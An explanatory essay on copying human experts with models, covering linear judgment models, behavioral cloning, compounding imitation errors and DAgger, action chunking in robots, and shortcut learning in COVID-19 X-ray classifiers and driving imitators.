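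Experts also seemed to use something that the linear models left out. The average value of C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Experts may have combined the information in more complicated ways, or used information the researchers hadn't recorded. The difference may be exaggerated, though, because many laboratory studies didn't report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth counted the missing values as zero.

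Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which people received feedback on their accuracy, which they thought rare in working life. The models did better than the people in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. The margin was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, which is too small to rule out a tie. Kaufmann and Wittmann didn't find clear evidence that expertise affected the margin, but their figures suggest that a linear copy of a working expert usually does about as well as the expert. In a few tasks the people did clearly better than their models. For example, clinicians who estimated people's IQ from their responses to inkblots beat their models by about 0.15.

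Experts may also be better at seeing what matters than at combining what they see. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study by Hillel Einhorn of pathologists who examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. The pathologists rated each slide on nine features and also rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well. The formula was fitted to survival times, so it wasn't a copy of the pathologists' judgment, but it still needed their feature ratings.

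### The broken leg

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) revisits the best-known example of what a formula can miss, which comes from a 1954 book by Meehl. In the example, Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will predict that he stays home, but a formula that doesn't account for broken legs will still put his chances of going at 90 percent.

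Meehl accepted that people can notice such things, but he insisted on checking how often they were right to overrule the formula. Suppose 1,000 cases include two broken legs. A psychologist who catches both gets two cases right that the formula gets wrong. But if the psychologist also overrules the formula in three ordinary cases where it was right, the formula makes one more correct prediction overall.

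People seem to make too many exceptions to formulas. Dawes and colleagues report that in the few settings where researchers let people adjust a formula's predictions, the people did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, participants picked which of two baseball players had won an award, and the researchers told them that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they followed the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by following it every time.

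Recht argues that Meehl's way of scoring predictions practically guarantees this result. For each new case, a rule can use the prediction that would have scored best on all past cases with the same recorded information. If the future resembles the past, no judge with the same information can do better on average. Recht cites a review of 136 comparisons between clinicians and formulas or other mechanical rules, though not all the rules were copies of clinicians. The rules were clearly more accurate in 46 percent of the comparisons, about equal in 48 percent, and clearly less accurate in fewer than 6 percent.

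An average score can hide the cases that matter most. The fire officer's order to leave a burning house just before the floor collapsed was one decision among hundreds in his career, so a formula could miss it and still match him on nearly all the others. Treating a failure to retreat before a collapse as a much worse error than a needless retreat would bring the score closer to what people care about. But the formula would also need a record of the heat and quiet that worried him.

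Dawes and colleagues reply that a model's owners can add new information and update the weights as results come in. That works for broken legs once someone has noticed that they matter. Recht lists the erosion of expertise among the shortcomings of algorithmic systems, and an organization that let its experts go might have nobody left to notice the next factor the model is missing.

### Cloning pilots

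Computer scientists copied experts for a different reason. In *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, Sammut (1996) reports that some container crane operators move swinging loads much better than their colleagues, and better than automatic systems, but can't explain how. In 1990 Donald Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie first demonstrated a way around this problem, on a pole-balancing task. They recorded what a skilled person did and had a machine-learning program turn the recordings into rules. Michie later called the method behavioral cloning. He and his colleagues wanted rules that people could read, so that a clone would reveal the operator's skill as well as reproduce it.

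*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an experiment with a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from takeoff to landing, and produced about 90,000 records of the plane's state and the pilot's action. For each pilot, a program built separate decision trees for the stick's two directions of movement, the thrust and the flaps. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. One pilot's takeoff tree amounted to pulling back on the stick once the plane was moving, until the nose was four degrees above the horizon, and then leveling the stick. The researchers had built in a delay to mimic human reaction time, so the nose kept rising to about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's usual angle. The pilot would probably not have given four degrees as the rule.

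The clone flew more smoothly than its pilot. Michie and his colleagues had seen this in pole balancing and called it the clean-up effect. A pilot's record includes lapses of attention and the corrections that follow them. A large decision tree grows branches to fit these lapses and corrections, but pruning removes branches based on few examples, leaving a tree closer to what the pilot does consistently. Goldberg's models outperformed the psychologists they imitated for much the same reason.

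The flight clones had help that Goldberg's models didn't. The researchers pruned each tree until it could no longer fly the plane, then kept the smallest version that could. So they used success at the task to choose among the copies, although no tree learned from it directly. They also divided the flight into seven stages and wrote the code for switching between them by hand. Even so, a clone could fail completely in situations outside its training range, and Bain and Sammut blamed this partly on its having no representation of the pilot's goals.

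### A clone that worked but explained little

An experiment reported by Bratko in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* suggests that the readable rules of a successful clone can be a poor guide to how the operator really worked. Eight students had 150 attempts each to control a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. They had to bring the cart to the middle of a track and hold it there without letting the pole fall, and could only push left or right with a fixed force. They didn't know what they were controlling. They saw only four bars labeled A, B, C and D, which showed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed.

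Bratko asked two students who had succeeded at least once to write their skill as a computer program. After about a week, they had written several programs of about 30 lines and revised them many times, but none could complete the task. The best one brought the cart to the middle, but the pole fell when the program tried to slow the cart down. The students explained that some of their decisions were reflexes. They had also paid attention to how long a reading had been moving in the same direction, while their programs could use only its current value. Yet engineers can solve this problem with one line of code that adds up the four readings with suitable weights, then pushes right if the total is positive and left if it is negative.

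One of the students, Andrej Zalar, later tried cloning his own behavior. By then he knew what the system was and could watch an animation of it. He recorded two careful demonstrations, starting from opposite sides of the track, and gave them to a machine-learning program. With the right settings, it produced several clones that could do the task. But the clone that Bratko examined changed the direction of its push almost as often as the simulator allowed, about five times as often as Zalar did. Its movements looked more like those of the engineers' formula than like Zalar's, so he could learn little from it about how he did the task himself.

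Bratko thought the problem was the data. The clone had worked from exact numbers, but a person watching a pole can't read its rotation speed to several decimal places or calculate a formula before each push. So he replaced each number with "positive", "zero" or "negative" and added the direction of the previous push. He then deleted every record in which none of these values had changed, which left 400 of the 999 records.

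A decision tree trained on these simpler data revealed a strategy that a person could follow:

1. If you are pushing left and the pole is rotating left, keep pushing left.
2. If you are pushing left and the pole leans left but is swinging back up, keep pushing left until it is upright or nearly so.
3. Do the mirror image when pushing right.

These rules keep the pole rocking from side to side but don't specify exactly when to switch. Bratko found by experiment that switching at different angles on the two sides makes the cart drift in one direction, so an operator can steer the cart by adjusting the timing. He chose switching points that made the clone's control resemble Zalar's and added some simple rules for when to drift. The finished clone controlled the cart much as Zalar had, and it kept working when Bratko changed the starting position or the properties of the cart and pole.

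Some of the resemblance arose because Bratko had tuned the clone to look like Zalar. By Hoffman's argument, even a perfect match wouldn't prove that Zalar used this strategy. Still, a person could see and do everything the strategy requires in time, and it depends on recent history, as the students had said their own control did. Bratko reported no similar test of the earlier clone under changed conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that copying the human method more closely made the new clone more robust.

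### Outplaying everyone in the training data

A copy trained on many people can benefit from averaging as well as consistency. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed this with language models that learned chess by predicting the next character in written records of online games. Nobody told the models the rules or showed them a board. One model trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of around 1500.

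They did so only at the right temperature, a setting that controls how a language model chooses among possible outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to a player in the training data making that move. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. Suppose ten players face a position with one good move, and each finds it 60 percent of the time and otherwise makes a different blunder from the others. A model that copies these frequencies will play the good move 60 percent of the time, while one that always plays the most common move will play it every time.

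Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this for an idealized setting. A model that perfectly copies a mixture of experts does only as well as their average, so it can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts, which can beat the best one. A lower temperature can also help a model that copies a single expert by reducing random errors, as Goldberg's models did for individual psychologists. In the chess games, a temperature near 0 raised the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. The model seems to have improved mainly by avoiding occasional blunders.

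A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues found that these players' moves varied less in common positions, which leaves a majority vote with less to correct. They suggested that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. To reach 2000, a player has to see things that players at 1500 generally miss.

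Zhang and colleagues say that their model removes errors, but that their result gives no evidence of new abstract reasoning or of solutions a human expert couldn't have devised. Programs that learn chess by playing against themselves can go further, because they learn from winning and losing. A majority vote can also make a shared mistake more frequent. If 60 percent of players would fall for the same trap, a model that copies their frequencies will fall for it 60 percent of the time, but one that always plays the most common move will fall for it every time.

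## Why do small copying errors grow?

Most of the copies that matched or beat their experts made separate judgments, so one mistake didn't lead to another. When a copy flies a plane, a mistake can lead to more mistakes, so the copy can crash even if it agrees almost perfectly with the pilot on the pilot's own flights.

### From one slip to a lost task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes H steps, and the copy errs with probability e at each step when someone tests it on situations from the expert's own work. The argument goes like this:

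1. The copy starts in the kind of situation the expert faced, so its chance of an error at the first step is e.
2. An error can take it somewhere the expert never went. The error rate e tells us nothing about how it will do there, so it may get every later step wrong.
3. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is at most t × e.
4. If the copy loses every step from its first error onward, it loses on average at most e + 2e + ... + He steps. This sum equals e × H(H + 1)/2, which is never more than e × H².

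Doubling the length of a task can therefore almost quadruple the loss. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a copy that never recovers loses about 4.9 steps of a 100-step task on average, but about 18.8 steps of a 200-step task.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more exact version of the sum. The copy makes its first error at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), and then loses that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. For e = 0.01 and H = 100, the average loss is about 37 steps. If the copy corrects each error at once, it loses only 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average. Both copies agree with the expert 99 percent of the time in situations the expert encounters, so we can't use that figure to tell them apart.

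### Asking the expert again

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) used laps driven by a person to train a simple linear model to steer a racing-game kart from the screen image. The kart could fall off the track at any point. It fell off just as often after the model was trained on more of the person's laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

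They also trained a copy to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning program that played almost perfectly. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle. The copy often got stuck right against one, because its training included no examples of getting past an obstacle from that position.

Their remedy was DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert at work and train a first copy.
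2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the copy, and go back to step 2.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off the track. The Mario copy learned to get unstuck because it kept getting stuck during training and the planner provided the right buttons to press.

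DAgger helps less when a copy's mistakes have little effect on the situations it faces next. Ross and colleagues tested it on handwriting recognition, with a model that used its guess at one letter to help identify the next. DAgger raised the share of letters read correctly only from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. Most of the information was in the image of the current letter, which an earlier wrong guess couldn't change.

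DAgger's guarantee depends on recoverability, meaning how many steps are lost to one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Let u be the largest such loss. DAgger's copy then loses at most about u × e × H steps, where e is now its error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. If an expert driver can recover from any mistake with a loss of three steps, a copy with a 1 percent error rate loses at most about 3 steps in 100. But if a wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, even the expert can't save the rest of the trip. In that case u can be as large as H, and the guarantee is no better than the one for ordinary cloning.

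DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training. The expert's answers can't be collected in advance, because nobody knows which situations the copy will get into until it acts. A company that has only a retired veteran's records can train the first copy but can't get past step 2. Letting a half-trained copy act can also be dangerous outside a game. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert take the controls some of the time in early rounds, which keeps a poor copy out of situations that a better one would never reach. But this requires even more work from the expert.

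Practice can replace some of the expert's help. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) analyzed generative adversarial imitation learning. The copy practices in the real environment or a simulator while a second model learns to distinguish its behavior from the expert's. The copy earns a reward when the second model classifies its behavior as the expert's. If the copy drifts into situations that never appear in the expert's records, the second model can easily detect the difference, so the copy learns to avoid drifting. They proved that the loss from this method grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the loss from cloning can grow with the square of the length. They caution that this slower growth doesn't make the method better overall.

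### Does the loss have to grow with the square?

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case. If a task has S possible situations and lasts H steps, and the learner gets N demonstrations, there are tasks on which any learner loses at least about S × H²/N. This remains true even if the learner can act for N episodes and question the expert as it goes.

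Small copying errors grow because the learner will sometimes reach a situation that never came up in training. It then has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads, and in the hardest tasks a wrong guess ruins everything that follows. Plain behavioral cloning already does about as well as possible in these tasks, so DAgger can't improve on it. DAgger did better in the racing game because a kart that has strayed toward the edge can usually steer back.

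An exact simulator helps in cases where questioning the expert doesn't. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm that copies the expert in every situation covered by the demonstrations. In other situations, it uses the simulator to stay as close as it can to the mix of situations the expert usually encounters. If the expert always responds to the same situation in the same way, this improves the guarantee by a factor of at least √H, where H is the number of steps, or about ten for a 100-step task.

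In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that cloning can often avoid quadratic growth without a simulator or further questions to the expert. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard error measure for training language models, and measured the chance of a mistake per episode instead of per step. The copy and the expert face the same situations until the copy first departs from what the expert would do. The chance that they disagree somewhere in an episode is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so a copy that rarely departs from the expert's recorded episodes will also rarely go wrong when it acts by itself.

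Even if one mistake ruins a whole episode, the average loss is then at most H times the chance that an episode contains a mistake. If 1 percent of 100-step episodes contain a mistake, the copy loses at most 1 step on average. In the earlier example, the copy erred on 1 percent of steps, so about 63 percent of episodes contained a mistake.

Foster and colleagues proved that the chance of a mistake per episode falls as the number of demonstrations rises, and that it needn't rise with the length of the task. Their proof has two main conditions, besides an expert who always responds to the same situation in the same way:

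- **The models that training can choose from must include one that acts exactly as the expert does.** Researchers call this realizability.
- **The copy must use the same internal numbers at every step, as language models do.** A longer task then doesn't automatically give it more to learn.

Under these conditions, the loss grows only in proportion to H, and no method of questioning the expert can do better on every task. Rajaraman and colleagues' limit still holds because it covers experts who may follow a different rule at each step, so a longer task has more rules to learn.

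Foster and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. Copies of a simulated walker and of a player of the Atari game Beamrider did no worse relative to their experts as the task got longer. But these experts were neural networks, and each copy had the same design as its expert, so the researchers knew that a perfect copy was possible. In another task, the expert had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Longer series required a more complex expert, and the copies got worse as the series got longer.

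A perfect copy of a human expert may not be possible. If a wholesaler judges a tuna partly by touching it, a model given only a photograph can't always act as he does. A perfect copy was almost certainly impossible in the early DAgger experiments too, since the copies were simple linear models and Mario's planner could read the game's internal state. Foster and colleagues note that when a perfect copy is impossible, the loss can again grow with the square of the task's length, and more demonstrations won't remove it.

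Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that questioning the expert can be especially useful when the copy can't represent everything the expert does. Their method, OVI, only needs a model that can represent how well each action would turn out if the expert took over afterwards. This can be much simpler than the expert's behavior, because experts may have complicated habits that don't affect the result. Viano and colleagues proved that such a model is enough if the expert can be questioned in the situations the copy reaches, but not if the copy learns only from recorded demonstrations. In simulated control tasks, OVI had its largest advantage over cloning and DAgger when the copy was a much smaller network than the expert.

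The expert in that experiment was also a neural network, so researchers could query it as often as they liked. Developers who train a small language model to imitate a larger one can do the same. But an organization copying a person has to decide which questions are worth the person's time and ask them before the person leaves.

### When actions are continuous

A copy that chooses among four or five grades can match the expert exactly, but one that decides how far to turn a steering wheel will be slightly off at every step. Foster and colleagues' argument doesn't cover the steering case, because it depends on the copy getting through most episodes without any error. How well the copy drives depends on whether its small deviations shrink or grow.

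Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small copying errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task, even when disturbances die out quickly by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. In some tasks of this kind, this can happen to any copy that also acts smoothly and predictably. A deviation of 0.1 millimeters that grew by 10 percent at each step would reach about 1.4 meters after 100 steps.

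The proof uses two possible worlds in which the demonstrations look the same. The expert's corrections work in each world, but those that work in one would make deviations worse in the other. A copy that did nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't be imitating the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a task of this kind and found that doing nothing, or acting at random, was worse than the trained copies at first but better than all of them by the end.

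If a system doesn't settle down by itself, like a pole balanced on a cart, then errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that has only the expert's recordings. These proofs show that some tasks behave this way, but not how common they are. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

Developers can create that spread on purpose. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyzed adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions and recording how the expert responds. The copy then gets examples of how to correct small deviations, including those that would otherwise grow. On a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that question the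 expert repeatedly. The expert has to be present for the recording but not for the training.

### Why does it help robots to act in chunks?

Robot developers had already found another remedy, called action chunking. The copy predicts a short sequence of actions from one observation, then carries out some or all of them before using a new observation. Nearly every large effort to train robots by imitation has used action chunking since 2023. Its benefit is surprising, because a robot can't correct its mistakes while it ignores new information.

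Zhang and colleagues argue that in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves, a copy that reacts to every new observation can turn its small errors into larger ones, whereas a copy that commits to a sequence of actions gives them time to fade. Another common explanation is that a copy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to make a mistake.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations by building copies that got some of the supposed benefits without chunking. A "delayed" copy chooses a new action at every step, so it makes as many decisions as an ordinary copy, but it bases each action on an observation from several steps earlier. The table gives success rates, in percent, for some of the simulated tasks. Libero-90 and Libero-10 are collections of 90 and 10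 tasks.

| Task | Ordinary copy | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Fitting a square nut | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Hanging a tool | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

The delayed copies matched chunking on many tasks, so making fewer decisions can't be the main benefit in those cases. Lazzati and colleagues suggest two reasons why old observations help. The first is that an earlier observation reflects less of the copy's own accumulated error, so it looks more like the training data. The second is that people's actions depend on what they were doing a moment ago. In one set of demonstrations, people reached for a drawer handle and paused for several steps before pulling. A copy that sees only the current image may pull at the wrong time because it can't tell how long it has been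 waiting, but a copy that works from an older image can learn the length of the pause.

A fixed delay wasn't enough for the task of hanging a tool. A copy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from observations of many different ages, and Lazzati and colleagues think this works like averaging the predictions of several models. When they ran a chunk-trained copy with a random delay at each step, it recovered most of the difference.

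Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, objects that explanations like these cover how errors arise but not what happens to them next. Goyal nudged a simulated robot arm slightly off its planned movement in 12 tasks and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank. In demonstrations of hanging a tool, the deviation clearly grew over the next 24 steps for 31.3 percent of starting points, clearly shrank for 1.4 percent, and showed no clear trend for the rest.

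This doesn't fit well with the stability explanation, which assumes that deviations reliably shrink. But much of the growth came in the first few steps, and the deviations then leveled off, so many of them may have been harmless. Goyal didn't measure how much they affected success.

When the copy chose a new action at every step, the deviation often stopped clearly growing but rarely shrank. The copies trained on a single task had learned from ordinary demonstrations, without examples of recovering from a nudge. Goyal concludes that developers should train copies to recover, since copies are unlikely to learn this from standard imitation.

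Memory may matter too. *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026), which tested a real two-handed robot on five tasks, reports that cutting the copy's chunks from 32 actions to eight made it shaky and much less successful when it had only the current observation. When it also had a record of the last 32 steps, the eight-action chunks worked best. Long chunks may therefore partly make up for a lack of memory. However, Lazzati and colleagues say that copies with a memory usually do very badly, and *BPP* (2026) found that long chunks help such copies by making them less likely to rely on misleading patterns in their history.

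### What good demonstrators rarely show

The disagreement over chunking is about how to limit the damage from errors. Either way, what a copy can learn about recovering from them depends on how often the expert had to recover in the demonstrations. If the expert slips once in 1,000 steps, a hundred demonstrations of 100 steps each will contain about ten recoveries among 10,000 recorded actions. A copy that slips once in 100 steps will need to recover ten times as often as the expert did, with only those ten or so examples to learn from.

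Smoothing out an expert's lapses can make this problem worse. Pruning made programs that copied human pilots fly more smoothly than the pilots themselves, but it probably also removed some of the few rules for getting a plane back on course.

A beginner's record would contain more mistakes, but a beginner may not know how to fix them. The most useful demonstrations show an expert correcting mistakes the expert wouldn't have made. In DAgger, the expert corrects the copy's mistakes, and when noise is added, the expert corrects random ones. Everyday records may also contain more recoveries than polished work does. An employee's keystroke log includes mistakes and the steps that undid them, which usually don't appear in the finished document.

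An organization can collect examples of experts correcting a copy's mistakes only while the experts are still there. A fire department could let a system trained to imitate its commanders manage simulated fires, and ask experienced commanders to take over whenever it got into trouble. The department would have to choose the simulations well, because small random changes in how a hose is aimed won't produce a fire hidden in the basement. If it waits until the commanders have retired, it will have many records of fires they kept under control, but few that show how they would have regained control of a fire someone else had mishandled.

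## Do models that match experts' labels use the experts' reasons?

Even if its errors don't compound, a model that copies an expert can fail because it may give the expert's answers for a different reason. Suppose a fish plant photographs its best tuna on a steel table and the rest on a wooden one. A model that relies only on the table will match the graders' labels, even in new photographs from the same plant, but at a plant with only steel tables it will give every fish a top grade.

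Researchers call this shortcut learning. Training does nothing to prevent it, because training rewards any feature that helps predict the expert's label. If the model can assign the right grade a probability of 0.99 from the table alone, learning about fat could reduce the error by at most about 0.01 per fish.

### X-rays from two sources

The Dreyfus brothers called their story of the tank-detecting network a legend, but medical models have failed in the same way. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported many models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models to find out what the models had learned.

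Like the earlier teams, they combined images from different sources. The COVID-19 cases came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, most of them cropped from scientific papers. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of the lettering, to identify the COVID-19 cases.

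DeGrave and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Their models averaged 0.992 on new images from the same two collections, but only 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. Models trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the original collections. This surprised the researchers, who had expected fewer shortcuts in images from one region. But the Spanish negatives all came from one hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals and a different period.

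The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This matters because X-rays in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of disease than those of people who merely tested positive, which might have explained the drop. The gap also appeared in simpler models.

To find the shortcuts, the researchers mapped the pixels that most affected each prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a separate network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. This network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also the letters and the borders of the image.

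Editing the images by hand gave more direct evidence. The researchers swapped the side markers between two X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from an uninfected patient. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two for the uninfected patient. For the infected patient, it fell only from nearly 100 percent to about 99 percent, so the model was also using other features. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

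Testing a model at a new hospital reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray about as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones. If more men than women test positive in both places, a model that relies on sex will keep some of its accuracy. In both datasets, the patient's position in the frame also differed between positive and negative images. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, though they didn't measure that share directly.

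Erasing the markers wouldn't have solved the problem either. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness, which vary with a hospital's equipment and software, can also predict the label. They split 46,894 normal X-rays into two random halves, changed the contrast of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. With no disease in any image, the network could only learn to detect contrast. They built a sharpness detector in the same way. On COVIDx, a public COVID-19 image collection, the contrast detector separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.81, and the sharpness detector did so with an AUC of 0.84.

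The researchers then compared a model trained on COVIDx with one trained on images from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. The positive and negative cases in the Henry Ford images came from the same hospitals and months. The table gives both models' AUCs.

| Training data | New images from the same source | Wisconsin | Spain | Public collection from many institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
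| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A buyer who looked only at the first column of scores would have picked the wrong model. The results support DeGrave and Janizek's advice in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases.

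### When the treatment gives away the diagnosis

Most of those labels recorded whether a patient was infected, not what a radiologist thought. A model that copies radiologists' conclusions can use another kind of shortcut, because an image may show what doctors have already done about the disease.

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. He then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80 percent had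 drains. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

The model therefore did worst on patients with an untreated pneumothorax, who needed it most because the condition can be fatal until it is treated and is usually harmless afterward.

The size of the pneumothorax doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, though doctors are more likely to drain large ones, which are also easier to see. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested a model of the same design on cases grouped by size. The model did poorly on cases without tubes in every size group, and notably better as the share of cases with tubes rose.

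Newer models have the same weakness. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained on X-rays paired with written reports. On a measure suited to rare diseases, five of them detected pneumothorax better when the patients had chest drains. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that wrongly reported a pneumothorax and, when asked for evidence, pointed to the chest drain.

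Before any treatment, dermatologists sometimes draw in surgical ink on the skin around a mole they find suspicious. Julia Winkler and colleagues found that these markings raised a network's melanoma scores for harmless moles, which increased its rate of false alarms, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019).

### The brake light

When a model imitates an expert over a series of actions, it can use the expert's actions as a shortcut. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One model trains on video that includes the dashboard, and another trains on the same video with the dashboard covered.

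Braking usually lasts for many frames of video, so a lit brake light is an excellent sign that the driver is braking. The first copy can learn to brake whenever the light is on. But on the road the light comes on only after the copy brakes, so the copy might not brake for a pedestrian. The second copy can't use the light, so it has to learn to respond to the pedestrian.

This is causal confusion, in which a copy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action, here an effect of it, as its cause. More recordings of the driver won't reveal the mistake, because the driver is still operating the brake in all of them. The mistake shows up only when the copy takes over, and the copy then drives worse than it would have without the extra information.

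De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained models on the same demonstrations, but gave only some of them the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. All the models predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly in recordings held back from training. But when they performed the tasks themselves, the models that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's moves better.

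The researchers had planted that shortcut, but they also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in which it arose naturally. Two models learned to drive in a realistic video game by imitating a demonstrator, and one also received a record of the car's recent path. That model predicted the demonstrator's actions better than the other did, but it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

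### Repeating the last action

A car's recent path is a problem because it reveals what the driver just did, and drivers mostly keep doing the same thing. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 99 frames and pulls away on the hundredth. A model that always repeats the previous action will match the driver in every frame except the hundredth, but when it drives the car itself, it will wait at the light forever.

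Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They trained copies to control six simulated robots from the robots' joint positions at the two most recent moments. In every task, the copy's next action was easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's was from its own. For a hopping robot, the prediction error was about an eighth as large for the copy as for the expert. More predictable copies tended to perform worse, and some copies controlling a running robot never got it moving.

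But the second observation also carried useful information, since a single set of joint positions doesn't show how fast a robot is moving. It improved the copies' performance in five of the six tasks. Developers therefore can't solve the problem just by removing past observations.

### Finding out which cues matter

An experimenter could find out whether the brake light makes the driver brake by switching it on and watching what the driver does. If the road is empty, the driver won't brake, so the light can't be the reason. Researchers call such a deliberate change an intervention. Interventions separate causes from things that merely accompany them, which is often impossible with passive recordings.

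De Haan and colleagues turned this idea into a training method:

1. Train one network that can act with any combination of its inputs switched off.
2. Let it attempt the task with different combinations, and record how well each attempt goes.
3. Estimate from the scores which inputs help, and keep only those.

With 30 inputs there are about a billion combinations, so the method estimates each input's contribution instead of trying every combination. In the two control tasks, it found the right inputs within tens of attempts. In Pong and one other Atari game, it did as well as a comparable copy that had never received the extra number.

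This method uses more than imitation because someone has to score the attempts. The researchers also tried asking the expert what to do in situations where the combinations led to different actions. In the control tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, which asks the expert about situations the copy has reached. It didn't work in the Atari games. Both versions need separate inputs that each represent one thing, which a camera image doesn't provide.

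Wen and colleagues' remedy needs only the original recordings. While the copy trains, a second network learns to predict the expert's previous action from the copy's internal numbers. The copy learns to make that prediction harder, but it can keep any information that also helps predict the next action. On the running robot, this raised the score from 820 to 1,250, close to the expert's 1,336. On a humanoid robot, the score rose only from 565 to 671, while the expert scored 4,963. The method did not significantly improve copies that worked from images.

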